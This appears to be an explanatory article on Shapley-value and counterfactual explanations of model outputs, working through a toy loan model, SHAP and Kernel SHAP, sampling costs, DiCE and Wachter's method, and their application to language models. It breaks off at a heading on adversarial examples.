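# Shapley-value and counterfactual explanations, and how far they apply to language models

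## Post-hoc explanations and the models they explain

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's output, produced after training and without changing the model. People want such explanations because training a modern model adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit the data, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the model produced a particular output. But people can change the input, run the model again and see whether the output changes. Shapley-value and counterfactual explanations both rely on this procedure, but people use them to answer different questions.

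A Shapley-value explanation scores how much each part of the input contributed to the model's output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, phrase the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" A feature is a part of the input that receives its own score, called its attribution, such as a person's debt, a word or a sentence. Attributions are measured against a reference, which is the input, or collection of inputs, that stands for "no features present". In an additive method, the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for the reference. The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing that difference among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it the basis of SHAP, a framework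 and software package for explaining predictions.

A counterfactual explanation of a model's output is a changed input, usually as close as possible to the original, that would produce a specified different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The paper's proposal came out of a legal dispute over whether European data-protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Much of that dispute rested on the assumption that explaining a decision means conveying the algorithm's internal logic, which may involve millions of interlocking variables and which companies have an interest in keeping secret. Wachter and colleagues argued that people can understand a decision, contest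 it or work towards a better one without knowing that logic, provided they know which external facts the decision depended on.

Shapley-value and counterfactual explanations can both be model-agnostic, which means that they need only the model's inputs and outputs, so a user can change the model and keep the same method of explanation. Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes a sequence common to model-agnostic methods, which sample data, alter it, collect the model's predictions for the altered data, and aggregate the results. The alternative to post-hoc explanation is to train a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a regression with few coefficients. Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of such a simple model is the model itself.

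Model-agnostic methods are also useful to people who have no access to the model's internals. Other attribution methods use gradients (which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input) or attention weights (which govern how strongly one position in a text draws on another). *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that neither is available when a company offers its model only through a proprietary interface. Model-agnostic methods still work in that case because they only require changing the input and observing the output.

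Explanations can also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as the decision on one applicant, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across a whole dataset. A feature that matters a great deal on average may be irrelevant to a particular case, and vice versa. Shapley-value and counterfactual explanations are local, although analysts often combine the Shapley values of many cases into a global explanation.

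*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known forerunner of SHAP, which was designed to explain any classifier. To explain how a text was classified, LIME creates many altered versions by deleting words at random and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a surrogate, a simple linear model that imitates the classifier on these versions, giving more weight to those closer to the original. The surrogate is limited to a handful of words, and its coefficients serve as their attributions. In one example, a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94 percent of messages held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those belonged to the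 atheism class.

### A loan model small enough to check by hand

A toy example makes it possible to follow the later calculations exactly. A lender's form has three yes/no features: a steady job (J), low debt (D) and a long credit history (H). Each equals 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model computes

score = 20 + 30J + 10D + 20JD

and the lender approves every application that scores 60 or more. The form records H, but the formula makes no use of it, so the eight possible forms produce only four different scores.

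| Steady job (J) | Low debt (D) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 20 | refused |
| no | yes | 30 | refused |
| yes | no | 50 | refused |
| yes | yes | 80 | approved |

Without the last term, 20JD, the score would need little explanation, because a steady job would add 30 points and low debt 10 for every applicant. The last term adds 20 points only when both features are present. This is an interaction, the part of the joint effect of several features that their separate effects do not account for. Because of it, a steady job adds 30 points for an applicant with high debt and 50 for one with low debt. Low debt adds 10 points without a steady job and 30 with one. An applicant with both scores 60 points more than an applicant with neither, and anyone attributing those points to the features has to decide how to count the 20 that belong to neither feature alone.

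The model also has two outputs that someone might want explained, the score and the decision, and the score can change without changing the decision. For example, an applicant without a job who pays off their debts gains 10 points but still gets no loan.

### How a language model produces an output

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word of a text by assigning a probability to every possible next word, given the words before it. In the book's running example, the text is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

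A language model's input units are tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, though names are often split. In Molnar's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post on applying attribution methods to language models, the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" becomes eight tokens, with "Krusty" split into "Kr" and "usty". Tokens tend to be smaller pieces of words in other languages. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

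The model first gives each token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In a simplified version of the example with a four-word vocabulary, Jurafsky and Martin give "all" a logit of 1.2 and "the" a logit of 0.9, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44 and 0.33.

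Probabilities are awkward to add and subtract because they cannot go below 0 or above 1. Log-odds have no such limits. The log-odds of an event are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability that it happens and the probability that it does not. They are zero at 50 percent, positive above it and negative below it. In the example, "all" has a probability of 44 percent, so its log-odds are about −0.24. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent, but raises 95 percent only to 98 percent. For two competing tokens, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities equals the difference between their logits. The logits of "all" and "the" are 1.2 and 0.9, so the difference is 0.3.

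Shapley-value and counterfactual methods need a number to explain, and a language model's next-token probabilities can provide one. Suppose a prompt (the text a user submits) quotes the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" and ends where the sentiment label should follow. Comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token turns the model into a classifier, and the logarithm of their ratio serves the same purpose as the score in the loan model. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* treats every prediction by a language model as a classification with one class for each token in the vocabulary, or about 200,000 classes for GPT-5. Anyone who wants an explanation must first pick the token to explain. For the Krusty Krab question, Molnar picks "No", the most likely reply, at about 36 percent. Some companies' interfaces hide these probabilities or show only the highest few, and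 outsiders then have to work from the text alone.

The simplest way to turn probabilities into text is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. For a given model and prompt, it produces the same text every time, and that text tends to be generic and repetitive. Most systems therefore sample, drawing the next token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would follow "so long and thanks for" in about a third of the draws. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. The system divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, which has the following effect on the four-word example.

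| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The candidates stay in the same order, but the gaps between them widen or shrink. At a temperature of 0.5, for instance, the log-odds of "all" over "the" double from 0.3 to 0.6.

The system generates longer answers by repeating the prediction step. Once it has chosen "all", it appends the word to the text and runs the model again on the extended text, which now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. Models that work this way are called autoregressive. A six-token answer therefore takes six predictions, each based on the prompt and the tokens already generated. A different second token would have changed the model's input from the third prediction onward.

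### A form and a prompt as inputs

The loan form is easy to analyze field by field because it has a fixed number of fields, their order makes no difference, and every field has another value that real applicants have. Changing D from yes to no produces a form that another applicant might have submitted. The form with "no" in every field can serve as a reference, as can the lender's whole file of past applicants. Tables of this kind are SHAP's original domain, and Sarpong and Commey judge them to be still its strongest fit. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) likewise traces attribution methods back to tabular prediction and computer vision.

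A prompt has no fixed length, and its meaning depends on the order of the words. It also has no obvious way to mark a word as absent, as "no" does for a field on the form. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, whereas deleting "film" leaves a fragment that hardly anyone would write. Replacing the word avoids the fragment, but someone has to choose the replacement. The number of possible deletions also grows quickly, since three fields allow eight combinations of present and absent features, while twenty words allow more than a million.

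Absence is hard to represent partly because of how language models are trained. An autoregressive model learns only to continue text. Developers can feed it padding or a string of zeros, but its training has not taught it to treat these as missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a less common type of language model, which learned by filling in tokens hidden behind a special mask token. Such a model saw the mask token often during training and learned to treat it as "no information at this position".

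The features and the output are less clear for a language model. On a form, each field is a feature. In a prompt, the sensible unit may be a token, a phrase or an entire reference document. The output to explain might be the probability of one token, one particular answer, or the tendency to give answers of a certain kind, since sampling can produce different answers to the same prompt.

### Which question calls for which explanation

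The choice between methods depends on what the person asking wants to know. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, match techniques to a bank of more than fifty user questions drawn from interviews with 20 designers about 16 machine-learning applications. The table below adapts the part of their scheme about the model's behavior.

| Question | Loan model | Language model | Suitable explanation |
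|---|---|---|---|
| Why this output? | Why did this applicant score 80? | Which words made "positive" more likely? | Attribution, for example Shapley values or LIME |
| What would have given a different output? | What would have got this applicant the loan? | Which edit would turn "positive" into "negative"? | Counterfactual explanation |
| What can change without affecting the output? | Would the loan survive a shorter credit history? | Which words could the user replace freely? | A rule stating which features suffice for the output |
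| What if this one thing changed? | What if the applicant lost their job? | What if the prompt named another actor? | Make the change and run the model again |
| How does the model work in general? | What does the lender reward? | What kinds of wording sway the model? | Global explanation |

Someone who asks "why not the output I expected?" may need an attribution or a counterfactual explanation, depending on whether they want to understand the result or change it. Suppose an applicant with a steady job and high debt scores 50 and is refused a loan. Compared with a form that has "no" in every field, the attribution is 30 points for the job and none for debt, because both forms show high debt. The counterfactual explanation is that the score would have been 80 if the applicant's debt had been low.

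## Calculating a Shapley explanation

An applicant with a steady job, low debt and a long credit history (J = D = H = 1) scores 80 in the loan model. The reference, a form with "no" in every field, scores 20. A Shapley explanation divides the 60-point difference, including the 20 points that come from the interaction between J and D, among the three features.

### From coalitions to attributions

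The analyst first chooses the features, the reference and the output to explain, which here is the score in points. These choices determine the value function v, which gives every coalition a number. To find v for a coalition, the analyst fills in a form with the applicant's values for the features in the coalition and the reference's values for the rest, then runs the model on that form. The table lists every coalition.

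| Features present | Form (J, D, H) | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 20 |
| J | 1, 0, 0 | 50 |
| D | 0, 1, 0 | 30 |
| H | 0, 0, 1 | 20 |
| J and D | 1, 1, 0 | 80 |
| J and H | 1, 0, 1 | 50 |
| D and H | 0, 1, 1 | 30 |
| J, D and H | 1, 1, 1 | 80 |

A feature's marginal effect on a coalition is the change in v when the feature joins it. J and D interact, so J's effect depends on whether D is already there. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average of its marginal effects when the features are added one at a time, in every possible order. H never changes the score, so only the order of J and D matters.

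| Order | J adds | D adds | H adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J before D | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| D before J | 50 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 |

Each of the first two rows covers three of the six possible orders, because H can come first, in the middle or last. The Shapley values are therefore 40 for J, 20 for D and 0 for H, and they add up to 80 − 20.

A simpler method, leave-one-out, removes one feature from the complete form and measures how far the score falls. The fall is 50 points for J and 30 for D. Together these make 80 points, 20 more than there are to divide, because each feature gets credit for the whole interaction. When two features duplicate each other, leave-one-out gives them too little credit. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010), which applied Shapley values to single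 predictions seven years before SHAP, illustrates this with the expression "1 OR 1". The result stays 1 if either value is hidden, so leave-one-out gives neither value any credit. Their method instead starts with both values hidden, when the chance of a 1 is three quarters. Revealing either value makes a 1 certain, and revealing the other then adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each value contributes one eighth.

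The result also depends on which output is explained and which reference is used, and attributions that differ for this reason are all correct answers to different questions. Suppose the applicant wants an explanation of the decision instead of the score, with approval counting as 1 and refusal as 0. The lender approves only forms with both a job and low debt, so whichever of the two comes second adds the full 1, and each has a Shapley value of one half. The job therefore counts twice as much as low debt in the score, but the two count equally in the decision. If the analyst explains the score again but uses an applicant with a job and high debt as the reference, J gets 0 and D gets 30.

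### The formula and its weights

For n features there are n! possible orders (n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n). If P stands for the features that come before feature i in a given order, the Shapley value of i is

φ(i) = (1 / n!) × Σ [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

where the sum runs over all the orders. Many orders have the same features before i and so repeat the same subtraction. Grouping them gives the second form of the formula, a sum over every coalition S that does not contain i:

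φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of features in S. The weight in the first bracket is the probability that, in a random order of all n features, exactly the members of S come before i. The members of S can be arranged before i in |S|! ways and the remaining features after it in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, so we multiply these two numbers and divide by n!, the total number of orders.

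With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of both other features. The weighted sum for J is 30/3 + 50/6 + 30/6 + 50/3 = 40, as before. Each size of coalition has the same total weight, regardless of how many coalitions have that size. With 20 features, the empty coalition has as much weight as all 92,378 coalitions of nine combined.

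Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate the same values in a third way. They break the model's output down into the separate effect of each feature and an interaction for every group of features, then divide each interaction equally among the group's members. For the loan applicant, J gets its own 30 points plus half of the 20-point interaction, for a total of 40, and D gets its own 10 plus the other half, for a total of 20. This is often the quickest way to calculate a small example by hand. It also shows that a single attribution leaves out how much of the value comes from interactions, because J would also get 40 points in a model that gave 40 for a job and had no interaction.

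### Why divide the points this way?

An equal split of the interaction may look like an arbitrary convention. The usual defence is a theorem by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 published *A value for n-person games*, a paper about what each player can expect from a cooperative game. Shapley deduced the value from three axioms, which later authors usually state as four. In terms of features, they are:

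- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one.
- **Symmetry:** two features that would add the same amount to every coalition containing neither get equal attributions.
- **Null player:** a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a value function is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions under those two.

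Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies the axioms for every possible value function. The loan model illustrates why. Its score above the reference is 30J + 10D + 20JD, and additivity allows the analyst to treat each term as a separate game. In the first game, D and H are null players, so efficiency gives all 30 points to J. In the second, D likewise gets all 10. In the third, H is a null player and J and D are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give them 10 points each. The general proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline, works the same way. Any value function is a sum of such terms, one for each non-empty coalition, and the axioms determine how to divide each one.

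*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (Young, 1982) replaces the null-player and additivity axioms with a single condition. If a player's marginal effect on every coalition rises or stays the same from one game to another, the player's share must not fall. The Shapley value is still the only allocation rule that satisfies this condition along with symmetry and efficiency.

Lundberg and Lee extended Young's result to explanations of models. Their theorem concerns additive explanations, which consist of a base value plus one number for each feature that is present. It requires three properties. Local accuracy means that the base value and the attributions add up to the model's output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency is Young's condition applied to two models. For example, if the lender raised the bonus for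 having both a job and low debt from 20 points to 30, J's attribution could not fall, and it would rise from 40 to 45. LIME, which chooses the weights in its regression by rule of thumb, can violate local accuracy or consistency.

The theorem also requires symmetry, Young's remaining axiom, which Lundberg and Lee describe as redundant in their setting. Without symmetry, a rule could always add the features in the order J, D, H and credit each with its marginal effect, which would make the loan applicant's attributions 30, 30 and 0. This rule has local accuracy, missingness and consistency for every model, and only symmetry rules it out.

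A larger gap is that the theorem applies to a given value function and doesn't help in choosing one. Shapley's paper assumed that the numbers assigned to coalitions represent the game adequately. Those numbers are often given when players divide a profit, but for a model the analyst sets them by choosing what replaces an absent feature. Each choice produces its own set of Shapley values, and every set satisfies all the axioms. Many analysts average the model's output over a set of data instead of using a single reference, which changes the values again. The claim that SHAP gives the uniquely correct attribution is therefore true only after the analyst has chosen how to represent absent features and which output to explain.

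Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit as the Shapley value does. In one task, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had either a fever or a cough, but 2 if the patient had both. Whichever symptom comes first adds 5 and the other then subtracts 3, so each has a Shapley value of 1. In the other task, three men earned money based on the highest score any of them achieved. Across the two tasks, the most common answers from groups of only 30 and 52 online participants agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks. This is some evidence that the Shapley value matches ordinary ideas of fair credit, but the participants knew the whole rule, so the result has little bearing on models that nobody can work through.

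### Sampling orders

The exact calculation requires the values of all 2ⁿ coalitions of n features, so each added feature doubles the work. Ten features require 1,024 model calls, and 50 features would take over 35,000 years at a thousand calls a second. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features.

The Shapley value is an average over orders, so the analyst can estimate it from a random sample of them. For each sample, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's procedure draws a random order and random values for the absent features, then runs the model once with the feature being explained and once without it. The average difference between the two outputs has no systematic error, and its standard error is σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the feature's marginal effects and m is the number of samples. In the loan model, J adds 30 or 50 points with equal probability, so σ is 10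 points. A hundred samples give a standard error of 1 point, and four hundred give 0.5 points.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculated the worst case for a model that outputs a probability, where every marginal effect lies between −1 and 1. Bringing 99 percent of the estimates within 0.01 of the true value would take about 65,000 samples per feature, regardless of the number of features. Actual models needed far fewer, and in tests on small synthetic data sets, about a thousand samples per feature kept the error reasonably low. On a medical data set with 279 features, however, explaining one prediction of one model took more than an hour on a laptop of the time.

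An analyst can save calls by following each order from beginning to end, because the n + 1 coalitions along the way give one marginal effect for every feature. The permutation method in the SHAP software then goes through the same order in reverse. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, count 2n model calls for the two passes together. They also proved a claim in the SHAP manual for which they could find no published proof: an order and its reverse are enough to give the exact Shapley values if the model has no interactions among three or more features. The loan model has no such interactions. The order J, D, H and its reverse give J marginal effects of 30 and 50, which average to its exact Shapley value of 40.

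A single pair can be far off when the interactions are more complicated. Mayer and Wüthrich constructed a five-feature example in which two features interact only with each other and the other three have a more complicated joint effect. One pair gave exact values for the first two features. For the other three it gave −1.55, 1.48 and 0.34, when the true values were −1.11, 0.60 and 0.78. Both sets add up to 0.27, because the marginal effects along any order must sum to the total difference. Attributions that add up correctly therefore don't show that the sample was large enough. The spread between repeated samples is a better guide. Users of the Python version of SHAP have to calculate it themselves, because its permutation method reports no standard errors, according to the notes to an R package from ModelOriented.

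### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with the SHAP framework, treats the problem as a regression. Like LIME, it fits a linear surrogate, but it weights the altered inputs differently. Kernel SHAP gives a coalition S the weight

w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. It then looks for the attributions φ that minimize

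Σ w(S) × [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φ(i) ]²

where the inner sum covers the features in S. The formula gives the empty and the full coalition infinite weight. In practice this means that the surrogate must match the model exactly at both, so the attributions have to add up to the total difference. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with all coalitions included, the best-fitting coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. They noted that econometricians had already published an equivalent result.

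The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions, which isolate single features best. With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. With three features, all six coalitions between the empty and the full one have the same weight, 1/3, and the regression can be solved by hand. J alone scores 30 points above the reference, which suggests an attribution of 30. D and H together score 10 above it, which leaves 50 of the 60 points for J. J's attribution is 40, which minimizes the sum of squared distances from 30 and 50. The same reasoning gives D an attribution of 20, midway between 10 and 30, and H an attribution of 0.

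When there are too many coalitions to evaluate, Kernel SHAP samples them with probability proportional to their weights and fits the regression to the sample. The original version had no way to determine how many coalitions were enough. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, found that its bias was negligible and that its variance was inversely proportional to the number of samples, as it is for sampled orders. They used this to calculate confidence intervals and proposed stopping once the largest standard error is below, for instance, 1 percent of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. They also recommended evaluating each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. Across four data sets, the original version needed between 2.5 and 14 times as many samples as the paired version to reach the same accuracy, with an average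 of about 9 times.

Kernel SHAP does better than sampling orders in some comparisons and worse in others. In Lundberg and Lee's experiments with decision trees, it needed fewer model calls than a sampler that estimated each feature separately. Mayer and Wüthrich compared the paired versions of both methods on a ten-feature example. A pair of orders was more informative than a pair of coalitions but required 20 model calls instead of two. For the same number of calls, Kernel SHAP performed better. However, if a model is a sum of parts that share no features, every sampled order gives each part its correct total, while Kernel SHAP can shift credit from one part to another.

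Researchers are still improving these estimators. *ShapleyOG* (2026) describes a family of methods that fit a surrogate to the sampled coalitions and calculate the surrogate's own Shapley values. The family includes Kernel SHAP and newer methods whose surrogates are polynomials or sets of decision trees. A more flexible surrogate can make better use of a small sample, but *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) points out that estimates from a surrogate of the wrong form may never converge to the true values, however many coalitions the analyst evaluates. Kernel SHAP's estimates do converge, even though its surrogate is only linear, because its weights guarantee the right coefficients.

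### What each method costs

The table shows how many model calls it takes to explain one prediction with a single reference.

| Method | 10 features | 50 features | 500 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coalitions (exact) | 1,024 | about 10¹⁵ | about 10¹⁵⁰ |
| Leave-one-out, for comparison | 11 | 51 | 501 |
| One order and its reverse | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 orders and their reverses | 2,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
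| Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampler, 1,000 samples per feature | 20,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Kernel SHAP, default budget | 2,068 | 2,148 | 3,048 |

The last row uses the default in the SHAP software, 2n + 2,048 evaluations, which RAPIDS, a library for data analysis on graphics processors, also uses for its version of Kernel SHAP. For ten features this is more than the number of coalitions that exist, so the analyst can evaluate them all. For 500 features it is about six evaluations for each coefficient in the regression. The number of evaluations hardly grows with the number of features, but the error may grow a great deal, and the analyst can only measure that growth with a standard error or a repeated run. Averaging over a data set multiplies every figure in the table by the number of rows, and a model whose outputs vary at random also needs repeated calls.

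For models built from decision trees, a method called TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values from the structure of the trees. Sarpong and Commey give its running time as proportional to the product of the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, so the work no longer doubles with each added feature. However, TreeSHAP needs access to the model's internals. It also often uses a different value function, and Mayer and Wüthrich caution that its results usually differ from those of the sampling methods for that reason.

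*Verified SHAP* (2026) presents a method for neural networks that produces either exact values or guaranteed upper and lower bounds. The paper compares it with Kernel SHAP on three tabular data sets. At the largest feasible sample sizes, Kernel SHAP took about two to six minutes, and the exact method finished sooner on two of the three data sets.

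## Finding a counterfactual explanation

An applicant with a steady job and high debt (J = 1, D = 0) scores 50 in the loan model and would have received the loan with low debt. The lender can find this counterfactual explanation by changing one field at a time and rerunning the model. The score falls to 20 without the job, stays at 50 with a different credit history, and rises to 80 with low debt. An applicant with neither a job nor low debt (J = D = 0) needs both to get the loan, because a job alone gives 50 and low debt alone gives 30.

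A counterfactual is valid if the model produces the specified output for the changed input, and minimal if it changes no more of the input than necessary. For the applicant with J = D = 0, a form that also changed the credit history would be valid but not minimal.

A form with three yes/no fields can be changed in only seven ways, so the lender can try them all. A field such as income can take thousands of values, and a model with many such fields needs a more systematic search.

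### The target and the distance

Wachter and colleagues treated the search as an optimization problem. They look for the changed input x′ that minimizes

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original input, f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The squared term is a penalty for missing that target, d is the distance between the two inputs, and λ determines how much a miss counts compared with distance. In training, an optimizer adjusts a neural network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and it adjusts the input instead, so the same software can do both jobs.

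The table applies the formula to the applicant with J = D = 0. The target is 80, and the distance is the number of changed fields.

| Change to the form | Score | Distance | Total, λ = 0.0001 | Total, λ = 0.0005 | Total, λ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 0 | **0.36** | 1.80 | 7.20 |
| steady job | 50 | 1 | 1.09 | **1.45** | 2.80 |
| low debt | 30 | 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 6.00 |
| both | 80 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | **2.00** |

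When λ is very small, the unchanged form has the lowest total. At 0.0005, the form with the lowest total is one that the lender would still refuse. Only a larger λ gives a valid counterfactual, so Wachter and colleagues raise λ in steps and solve the problem again until the output is close enough to the target. The optimizer can also get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall, so they start it from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

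Unlike a surrogate such as LIME's, a counterfactual comes from the model itself. Wachter and colleagues illustrate the difference with a curved function of one variable, where the user wants a score of −10 or below. A straight line that fits the curve well near the starting point predicts a score of −10 when the variable is −2.5, but the actual score there is 91.5. A counterfactual search finds that 2.15 meets the target, but it doesn't show the slope at the starting point, which the line describes correctly.

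### What counts as close

The distance has to make different features comparable. If it simply added up raw changes, £1,000 of income would count a thousand times as much as a year in a job. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's spread in the data:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

The sum runs over all features k, and MAD stands for median absolute deviation, the median distance of the data from their median. For incomes of £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £90,000, the median is £30,000. The distances from it are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £60,000, so the MAD is £10,000. It would still be £10,000 if the highest earner made £900,000, but the standard deviation would be many times larger.

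Adding absolute changes, rather than their squares, tends to keep the number of changed features small. Suppose two features affect the output equally and reaching the target takes one unit of change in total. The absolute distance is 1 whether one feature changes by a full unit or both change by half a unit. The squared distance is 1 for the single change but only 0.5 for the split, so minimizing it changes both features. If one feature has slightly more effect than the other, minimizing the absolute distance changes only that feature, while minimizing the squared distance still changes both.

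Wachter and colleagues compared distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), their score on the entrance exam (LSAT) and their race. They looked for changes that would give a student an average predicted grade. The table shows the results for two of their five students.

| Distance | Black student (GPA, LSAT, race) | White student (GPA, LSAT, race) |
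|---|---|---|
| Original data | 3.3, 28.0, Black | 2.7, 18.3, white |
| Squared, unscaled | 5.3, 28.9, white | 8.4, 20.6, white |
| Squared, scaled by standard deviation | 3.4, 33.4, white | 2.9, 34.1, white |
| Absolute, scaled by MAD | 3.3, 33.5, white | 2.7, 34.9, white |

Without scaling, the search produced grade averages that no student could have, because one grade point counted the same as one exam point. With the absolute distance, the search did not change the grade average. The optimizer at first treated race as an ordinary number and gave it values such as −0.3. The researchers fixed this by running the search once for each permitted value and keeping the closer result.

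For the Black student, all three distances led to a counterfactual with a different race, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the model ignores race. The white student's counterfactuals left race unchanged, although the same model made both predictions.

MAD scaling fails for many yes/no features because the MAD is zero when more than half of the people in the data have the same answer, and the formula then divides by zero. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) use a distance of 1 for any changed category and 0 for an unchanged one, as in the loan calculation above. They considered using the frequency of each category but noted that it may be a poor guide to how hard a change is to make. For example, a university degree is hard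 to obtain even if many people have one.

### Later additions to the search

Mothilal and colleagues' method, DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), replaces the squared penalty with a hinge loss, which is zero for every output safely on the desired side. For a model that outputs a probability of approval, the loss is zero once the log-odds reach 1, a probability of about 73 percent. The squared penalty also grows when the output overshoots the target. If the target in the loan model is the approval threshold of 60, an applicant with a job and high debt falls 10 points short, but with low debt would overshoot by 20. The squared penalty is therefore larger for the approved form than for the refused one, and no value of λ will lead the search to the valid counterfactual. Setting a very high target instead makes the search change more than approval requires.

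DiCE also returns several counterfactuals, so a person who can't make one change may be able to make another. Its objective rewards diversity using the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + distance) for each pair of counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals at distance d, the reward is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1, and close to 1 if they are far apart.

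In tests on four data sets about income, credit and bail, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when Mothilal and colleagues requested ten per person. Simply restarting the search at random points often produced duplicates or invalid results, especially on the bail data. Making DiCE's counterfactuals diverse also put them further from the original input. The share of valid counterfactuals depends on the data too. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), it was 100 percent on two credit data sets with DiCE's default settings, but between 68 and 99 percent on hospital triage data.

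One of DiCE's examples concerned a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education, who worked 45 hours a week in a service job. The model predicted an income of no more than $50,000. DiCE found four ways to change the prediction:

- a master's degree, marriage, being male and being 65 years old
- a doctorate, self-employment and being 34
- a white-collar job, marriage, a 33-hour week and being 47
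- a professional degree, marriage and a 57-hour week

All four are true of the model, but few people would accept them as advice. Several additions to the search can make the results more useful.

A counterfactual that changes only a few features is easier to understand and perhaps easier to act on. After the main search, DiCE takes the numerical features that changed only slightly and resets them to their original values one at a time, as long as the model still gives the desired prediction.

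**Fixed features and permitted ranges.** The user can exclude counterfactuals that change age or race, or cap income at a realistic level. These limits make sense when the counterfactual is meant as advice, but someone checking the model for discrimination should leave race free to change. In the bail data, one counterfactual showed that the model would have favored release if the defendant had been white.

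A counterfactual can combine values that are each permitted but impossible together, such as a higher degree at a younger age. In an experiment on diabetes risk, Wachter and colleagues kept each variable within the range of the training data, which rules out impossible values but not impossible combinations. Later researchers made realism part of the search. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) cites work that uses prototypes, or typical examples, to guide the search, and *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) cites DACE, which takes the distribution of the data into account. Realistic counterfactuals are usually further from the original, because the closest valid input may be one that hardly any real person resembles.

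The search can work with or without gradients. Gradients make it efficient even with many features, but the version of DiCE that Mothilal and colleagues tested needs a differentiable model and access to its internals. It can't search a decision tree this way, because the tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps, so there is no useful gradient to follow.

Chris Russell, one of Wachter's co-authors, developed a way to find counterfactuals for linear models using integer programming, which optimizes over whole-number choices. CFNOW is more general. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes it as a two-step method that first looks for any input that changes the classification, then brings that input closer to the original.

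If all the features are yes/no, the analyst can also try changing each feature alone, then every pair, then every group of three. The first counterfactual found this way changes the fewest possible features. Trying up to three changes takes at most 1,350 model calls with 20 features and 20,875 with 50.

### The difference from adversarial examples

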